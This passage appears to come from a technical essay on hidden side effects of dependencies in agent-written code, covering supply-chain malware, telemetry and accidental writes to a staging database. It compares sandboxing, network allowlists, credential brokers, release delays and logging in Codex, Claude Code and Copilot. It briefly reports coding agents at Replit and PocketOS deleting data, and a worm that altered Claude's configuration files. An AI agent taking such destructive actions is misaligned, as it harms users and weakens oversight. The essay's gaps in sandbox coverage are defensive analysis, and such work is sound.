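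The agent would also need to look for more than malware. A usage count sent to a vendor isn't malicious, and a model asked for a security review might reasonably leave it out. Bagmar and Saraf tested only whether agents notice security problems, so their results don't show how well an agent would list ordinary side effects. In the staging database example, an agent that read every package would learn that Flyway applies migrations at startup, but it would also have to check which database the environment variables named.

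### Code written by people

The argument's four premises hold whether a human or an agent wrote the code. Human programmers use the same libraries, and their reviewers face the same unread dependencies. The developers in Hamer and colleagues' survey described their own habits, and log4j's hidden lookup long predates coding agents.

Agents remove some of the partial safeguards that people provide. Survey respondents said they examine a package more closely when they first add it than when they update it, and an agent now often makes that first choice. A human author may also notice that the terminal is connected to staging, and a reviewer can ask the author about it later, but an agent may have no memory of the session. It is not known how much these safeguards achieve. Bagmar and Saraf did not test human developers, so their experiment can't show that agents install packages less safely than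 people do.

### What a review can establish

Reading the agent's code is the best way to learn what the agent was trying to do and whether its logic is sound. A reviewer can see that a discount has the wrong percentage, that a query lets outsiders insert commands, or that a script deletes a folder. Some of the most damaging external effects are visible in the code, including the deletions by the Replit and PocketOS agents.

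A review also shows what data the code passes to each library. In the shop example, `find_order` returns the full text of an order to OpenAI's SDK. This doesn't show the reviewer that the SDK uploads traces, but the reviewer can see that the data are sensitive and check the SDK's documentation before approving the code. The data a library receives are usually a good guide to what it might send, unless the library is malicious and also searches the machine for passwords.

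The agent's code is therefore good evidence of the effects explicit in it, but weak evidence that there are no others. How weak depends on the project. If a script uses only familiar parts of the standard library and runs in an empty container, a reviewer may be able to predict nearly everything it will do. But the same reviewer could read every line of the discount test without learning that running it would rename a column in the team's staging database.

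## Limiting and recording what dependencies can do

If the discount test had run without network access, it would have failed to connect to staging and the column would have kept its name, even if nobody knew that Flyway applies migrations at startup. The main advantage of limiting what code can do as it runs, rather than reviewing it, is that a limit can work even when nobody has predicted the effect. Teams can combine such limits with install-script allowlists, pre-install checks and telemetry opt-outs.

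### Installing packages before the agent starts

An agent usually needs the internet to download packages, but it can often edit files and run tests without it. Codex cloud, which runs OpenAI's coding agent on the company's servers, therefore runs setup scripts before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the scripts have full internet access, but the agent's access is off by default. Users can turn it on for each environment.

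Suppose a setup script installs `salesplot`. During setup, an install or build script could contact any server. When the agent later runs `report.py`, the package's update check fails and stops the import, which gives the agent a reason to look into the package. With Graphiti, the agent would see no such failure, because Graphiti ignores telemetry errors.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex cloud makes an environment's secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Setup may need a secret, for example to download private packages. But by default, code that runs during installation can access both the internet and the secrets, while code the agent imports later can access neither. Removing the secrets after setup therefore protects least against install scripts, so it makes sense to give setup only the secrets it needs.

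In Claude Code's cloud environments, users can supply a setup script that runs with administrator rights before Claude Code starts. The environment's variables aren't set when the script runs, and Anthropic doesn't add stored keys to the script's requests. Code that runs during installation can therefore use the network but not the credentials configured for the agent, unless someone has put them in the script. The agent also has network access by default, but only to a list of permitted hosts.

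If setup takes less than about five minutes, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the files and starts later sessions from it. It rebuilds the snapshot after about a week, or sooner if the user changes the setup script or the permitted hosts. Install scripts in the setup phase therefore run once for many sessions, and any files they write carry over to those sessions. If Anthropic had built a team's snapshot during the three hours when the malicious axios release was on npm, later sessions could have started with files from that release even after npm removed it. That team should change the setup script to trigger a rebuild.

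Separating installation from the agent's work is less convenient when the agent finds partway through a task that it needs another package. With Codex cloud's default settings, the agent can't download it, so the user has to add it to the setup script or permit network access. Claude can install packages during a session, and they don't carry over to other sessions.

### Network allowlists

A network allowlist is a compromise between no internet access and full access. In Codex cloud, a user who turns on access can start with an empty list, use a ready-made list of domains for common dependencies, or allow every domain. The user can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods for reading. Package downloads use GET, but telemetry usually uses POST, so this setting can block many telemetry messages even to allowed domains. The update check in `salesplot` is a GET request,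 so only the domain list would block it.

GitHub puts a firewall around Copilot cloud agent, the coding agent that runs on its servers. By default, the firewall allows access to the package registries of a dozen programming languages and to sources of operating system packages and containers. The agent can install a package, and the package's install script may run, but the script can't contact servers the firewall doesn't allow. In the axios attack, the install script had to fetch a backdoor from the attackers' server. A firewall like this should have blocked that request.

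According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool inside the GitHub Actions environment. It doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers. The same `npm install` command can therefore have different network access depending on whether the agent runs it through its shell tool or it runs as a setup step. The exclusion of MCP servers matters too, because an MCP plugin brought the malicious LiteLLM release to FutureSearch's machine.

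Claude Code's cloud environments can be set to no, limited or full network access. New environments start with access limited to a default list of hosts. In November 2026 that list included the main package registries, but also large parts of Amazon's and Google's cloud services and two monitoring companies, Datadog and Honeycomb. It didn't include PostHog or Sentry. The list would therefore block Graphiti's usage message, which goes to PostHog, but permit a similar message from a library whose maker uses Datadog. The list covers hosts that developers often need and wasn't designed as a telemetry policy. Users can leave out the default list and name their own hosts, but then they have to work out which ones their project needs.

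On a developer's own computer, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. By default, commands have no network access and can write only to the project's folder and temporary folders. The network limits also apply to any program a command starts, so they cover library code as well as the agent's own code. If the user turns on network access, it is unrestricted unless they also turn on a proxy, which allows connections only to listed hosts. By default, the proxy also blocks private network addresses, which company staging databases often use.

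With the network off, the discount test would fail, and Codex might ask the developer for permission to run the test with network access. The request would show the command `./mvnw test`, which looks harmless, and a busy developer could easily approve it. But a test of a discount calculation shouldn't need the network, so the request at least gives the developer a chance to ask why this one does.

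When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, Copilot also adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. Reviewers can then see a hidden side effect next to the code, which none of the review methods in the previous section made possible. Requests to permitted hosts don't produce a warning.

### Isolated environments

An isolated environment limits what code can find as well as what it can reach. Each Claude Code cloud session runs in a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the project from its repository, so it doesn't have passwords or settings that exist only on the developer's computer. The machine comes with PostgreSQL and Redis, which the agent can start when a test needs a database.

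This is a good remedy for the staging accident. The developer's leftover `SPRING_DATASOURCE_URL` wouldn't exist in the virtual machine, so Spring Boot would use the local database named in the test configuration. Flyway would still apply migration 8, but only to a database that nobody else uses, and the discount test would still pass.

A team can undo this protection by configuring the environment badly. Any command in a session can read the environment's variables, and if an organization shares one environment, every member's sessions receive the same values. Anthropic warns against storing secrets there. If someone put the address and password of the staging database in a shared environment, the accident could happen to anyone on the team instead of just one developer. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data.

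Developers can also run an agent in a container on their own machine. OpenAI publishes an example container with a firewall for Codex, but warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox inside a container, a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials. The container limits the loss to its contents, so the possible damage depends on what developers put in it.

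Limits on writing files stop some smaller effects. In the default local sandbox, `salesplot` couldn't create its cache folder in the user's home directory. Codex also keeps three project folders read-only: `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.agents` and `.codex`, which can hold the agent's settings. This protects against library code that alters the agent's configuration, a tactic similar to the August worm's use of Claude's configuration files.

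### Credentials that code can use but not read

Malicious packages often search a machine for keys. A credential broker keeps the keys somewhere else and adds them to outgoing requests. In Claude Code's cloud environments, a user stores a key together with the hosts that should receive it. Code in the session sends its request without the key. After the request leaves the virtual machine, Anthropic's proxy checks the destination and adds the key if the host matches. The key never appears in an environment variable or a file.

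OpenAI recommends the same arrangement. It also notes that a secrets manager doesn't help if a program copies the secret into the agent's environment, where agent-generated code can read it. For agents that run on its own servers, OpenAI offers stored credentials whose real values stay outside the sandbox.

A broker protects a key from theft but doesn't limit which parts of a program can use it. Anthropic's proxy adds the key based on a request's destination, so requests from a library get it just as requests from the agent's own code do. The authority is still ambient in Miller and colleagues' sense, even though the key is hidden. Brokers also suit web services better than databases, because programs normally send a database password through the database's own protocol.

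The permissions on each credential therefore matter. Anthropic's separate proxy for GitHub limits a session's GitHub API access to the repositories attached to that session, and it rejects attempts to delete branches. It doesn't limit which branches the agent can update, and Anthropic refers users to GitHub's branch protection for that. In the staging example, a read-only database account would have stopped the migration. The application would probably have failed to start, and the agent would have learned from the error that Flyway had tried to change the database.

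Stolen credentials are less useful to an attacker if they expire quickly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how npm and PyPI apply this idea to publishing. A project can register an automated workflow as its trusted publisher, and the workflow then proves its identity to the registry instead of using a maintainer's stored credentials. The workflow can also sign a record of how it built the package, using a certificate that soon expires. This would have left less for attackers to steal in cases like LiteLLM's. However, short-lived credentials don't protect against a library that acts immediately, such as Flyway, which can rename a column in well under a second.

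### Release delays

A release delay, or cooldown, makes a package manager ignore versions that came out too recently. If a project permits axios 1.14.0 or later and the delay is one day, the package manager picks the newest permitted version that is at least a day old. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says that people usually detect malware quickly, so waiting 24 hours will most likely avoid it. pnpm has used a one-day delay by default since version 11.

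Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day delay 40. The axios and LiteLLM releases were both gone well within a day. However, the sample comes from published accounts, so it leaves out undiscovered attacks, which a delay is least likely to stop.

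By default, pnpm does not enforce the delay strictly. If no permitted version is old enough, it installs a newer one anyway, so a project that asks for exactly the latest version may get it at once. Setting the delay explicitly makes it strict, at least since version 11.1.3.

It is less clear how well delays would work if everyone used them. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack because it had installed the new release. If every company had waited a day, somebody else would have had to find the problem. Security companies scan new releases without waiting for users to install them, so they could still detect attacks, but it might take longer.

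Release delays began as protection against withdrawn packages. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), the update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the main motive for release delays in 2025. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, and found that 135 of them (9%) had adopted its release delay, called a cooldown, by the end of April 2026. Most chose seven days. Where the researchers could identify a purely security-related reason for adopting it, that reason was usually a warning from an automated checking tool.

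Dependabot's cooldown applies only to the updates that Dependabot proposes. When a coding agent runs `npm install`, npm's own minimum-release-age setting applies instead. Classmethod's *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age* therefore sets both to 21 days. The software developer Simon Willison notes that npm has had this setting since version 11.10.0, released in February 2026. In March, pip accepted only a fixed cutoff date, so its users had to keep moving the date forward.

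### The TanStack incident

OpenAI had already decided to introduce release delays more widely when it was attacked again. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), malware from a compromised release of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, affected two employees' devices. The malware accessed some of the internal source code repositories available to them and took a limited amount of credential material.

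The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications. The company began replacing them and gave Mac users until 12 June to update, five weeks after the deadline it had set following the axios attack. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its software or misused the stolen credentials.

After the axios attack, OpenAI had sped up its staged rollout of several controls, including `minimumReleaseAge`, a pnpm setting that delays the installation of new releases. The two affected devices didn't have the new configuration yet. OpenAI says the configuration would have prevented the download. That is plausible, since the malicious package was new, but the incident didn't test the delay. The incident is better evidence that partial coverage is risky, because two machines without the setting were enough to expose certificates for the company's main products.

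OpenAI's account doesn't mention a coding agent, but agents face the same coverage problem because an agent on a laptop uses that laptop's package manager settings. A team that starts all its agents from one centrally managed environment only has to configure that environment.

### What a delay costs

A release delay holds back good releases along with bad ones. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) disputes the claim that delays have no downside, because users also wait longer for bug fixes and for repairs to known vulnerabilities. insanitybit argues that teams often can't wait for the vulnerability repairs, and doubts that delays are effective at all.

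codenote's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes a case from December 2025. A team needed a security patch that was less than 24 hours old, and pnpm wouldn't install it. The team considered turning the delay off, but someone might have forgotten to turn it on again, and other new releases could have slipped in meanwhile. Instead, it exempted the packages that needed the patch. This worked because people knew about the vulnerability and knew which packages to exempt.

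Dependabot's security updates skip the cooldown, as Classmethod notes. However, Dependabot opens a security update only after someone has published an advisory about the vulnerability. If a maintainer releases the fix a week before publishing the advisory, Dependabot treats the fix as an ordinary release for that week, and the cooldown applies.

A seven-day minimum age for releases would make little difference to many projects, because they already take much longer than that to install fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases that fixed vulnerabilities. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of using Dependabot and 10.4 days for those that had configured it to propose every new version.

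The delay mainly hurts projects that update quickly. If Dependabot waits seven days before proposing an update, maintainers still need time to review it, so the delay may add a full seven days to the time an update takes. Projects that use coding agents are also likely to be affected, since an agent can install a fix within minutes of its release. Even so, a one-day delay with exceptions for urgent patches seems worthwhile for most teams. It would have kept out most of the malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample, and few vulnerabilities are so urgent that a day matters.

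Delaying installation of a new release doesn't prevent effects that the library's maker intends. Sentry's new defaults, for example, are the same however long a project waits to install the release. According to Datadog, delays also don't protect against accidentally insecure code, because such flaws usually go unnoticed for much longer than the delay.

### Recording processes and connections

Recording can show what a dependency did, though it doesn't prevent anything by itself. The operating system can log every program that starts, and often the files each one opens, while a network monitor can log connections. Because these logs are separate from the package, they can survive even if the package removes traces of what it did, as the malicious axios dependency did.

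*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an attack can be seen in such logs. The researchers recreated seven attacks based on real incidents. Four involved malicious PyPI or npm packages, and the other three involved a trojanized commercial program, a compromised build process and a tampered machine-learning model. Ordinary activity such as browsing and software updates ran alongside the attacks. The resulting dataset, SynthChain, has about 590,000 log records, of which 2,919 (0.5%) contain a known trace of an attack.

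The researchers then wrote rules to detect the main stages of each attack in the logs, such as installing the package, downloading further code and sending data. The rules detected 39% of the expected stages with the best single log source and 48% with all sources. The best pairs of sources reached 64%, but only three of the seven attacks had such pairs, so this result doesn't show that using two sources is better than using all of them. When the rules used several sources, they never flagged harmless activity as a stage of an attack.

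These percentages partly measure the rules. When the researchers checked 14 missing stages by hand, they found that the rules had been too cautious in ten cases, and that the evidence was ambiguous in the other four. A separate count of finer steps gives a better idea of what the logs contained:

| Kind of step | Steps that left a trace |
|---|---|
| Getting in, running code, contacting a server, sending data and similar | 31 of 31 |
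| Exploring the machine, collecting data, taking credentials | 6 of 16 |

Nine of the ten invisible steps took place in the computer's memory, and the tenth was inside encrypted traffic. Logs of this kind are therefore good at showing that a program sent something, but often can't show what it had collected. For the order helper that uses OpenAI's SDK, a network log would show connections to OpenAI, which the developer expects if the program uses OpenAI's models. It wouldn't show that some of them carried a second copy of the customer's order.

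A second study, *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Tan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), looked at how detailed the records should be. The researchers built HetHunt, which points analysts to suspicious actions in the recorded run of a package. HetHunt gives an action a higher score if it is rare among harmless packages, and ranks each package by its highest-scoring actions. The researchers tested it on two collections. One has detailed records of 9,758 package runs from five registries, including individual files, commands and addresses. The other has records of 14,271 Python packages, mostly reduced to counts and categories.

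When HetHunt ranked packages from the summaries, all of its top 100 were malicious, compared with none when it used the detailed records. But the summaries gave analysts little to follow up. When the researchers labeled the top five actions for each of 50 packages, every action from the summaries was too general to identify a particular file or server. With the detailed records, 69% of the actions were specific, but most of these were packages reading their own files.

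More activity wasn't a sign of danger either. The most active third of the detailed test records came from 420 packages, all harmless. The two collections contain different packages, so the level of detail may not explain the whole gap in ranking. However, the summaries couldn't include the name of a file or server that nobody had recorded.

Recording also misses behavior that doesn't occur during the recording. A malicious package may do nothing in a test environment, and Graphiti's telemetry turns itself off during tests. Both studies looked for malware, so neither measured how well recording detects ordinary telemetry or an accidental migration. These ordinary effects should be easier to find than malware because makers of legitimate libraries seldom disguise them, but they may be harder to judge, since a connection to an analytics company isn't unusual.

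For writes to a shared service, the service's own log is often more useful than records on the agent's machine. A database can log the exact command that renamed a column, along with the time and the account. One way to connect that change to an agent is through the session transcript, which Anthropic's Claude normally links to when it creates a commit in a cloud session. The transcript shows which commands the agent ran and when, so a team could match a test run to the renamed column. It wouldn't normally show the migration itself, because Flyway ran it inside the test run.

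### The measures compared

| Measure | Install scripts | Import-time code | Telemetry | Shared writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate setup phase | Run before the agent starts, usually with network access | Has no network access if the agent works offline | Blocked if the agent works offline | Blocked if the agent works offline |
| Network allowlist | Blocks unlisted hosts, but may not cover setup | Blocks unlisted hosts | Blocks unlisted vendors | Blocks unlisted services |
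| Isolated environment | Less to find or damage | Less to find or damage | Little effect on usage counts | Avoids leftover addresses and passwords |
| Narrow or short-lived credentials | Less to steal | Less to steal | Little effect unless sending needs a key | Blocks writes that the account doesn't permit |
| Release delay | Avoids malware that others find in time | Avoids malware that others find in time | No effect on intended telemetry | No effect on intended features |
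| Recording | Shows programs, files and connections | Shows the same, if the code runs | Shows the connection, rarely the contents | Shows the write, but not whether anyone wanted it |

Shared writes are hardest to control when the task requires access to the service. Suppose the agent's job is to add test customers to staging. The network allowlist has to include staging, and the agent needs an account that can write to it. If the agent starts the application to do this, Flyway can apply migration 8 with the same account. The network log shows a Java program connecting to the expected database. The database's log shows the renamed column, but a planned deployment would leave the same entry, so only someone who knows the team's plans could tell that this was a mistake.

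The team could give migrations a separate account and keep its credentials out of the agent's environment. The agent could then add customers but not rename columns, because the two writes need different permissions. A separate account wouldn't help in the MLflow example, where a leftover run ID makes a training script add test results to an existing run. There, the wanted and unwanted writes are the same type of request, sent to the same server from the same account.

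Package registries have a similar problem, because publishing a release is also a shared write. pnpm has an optional policy that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier one, for instance because someone uploaded it by hand rather than through the project's usual workflow. An attacker with a stolen account might do that, but so might a maintainer who needs to repair an old version quickly. Santos-Grueiro tried the policy on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and it blocked 16. A single release caused 14 of those blocks: semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. None of the policy variants in the study could distinguish a recent fix like this from an attack.
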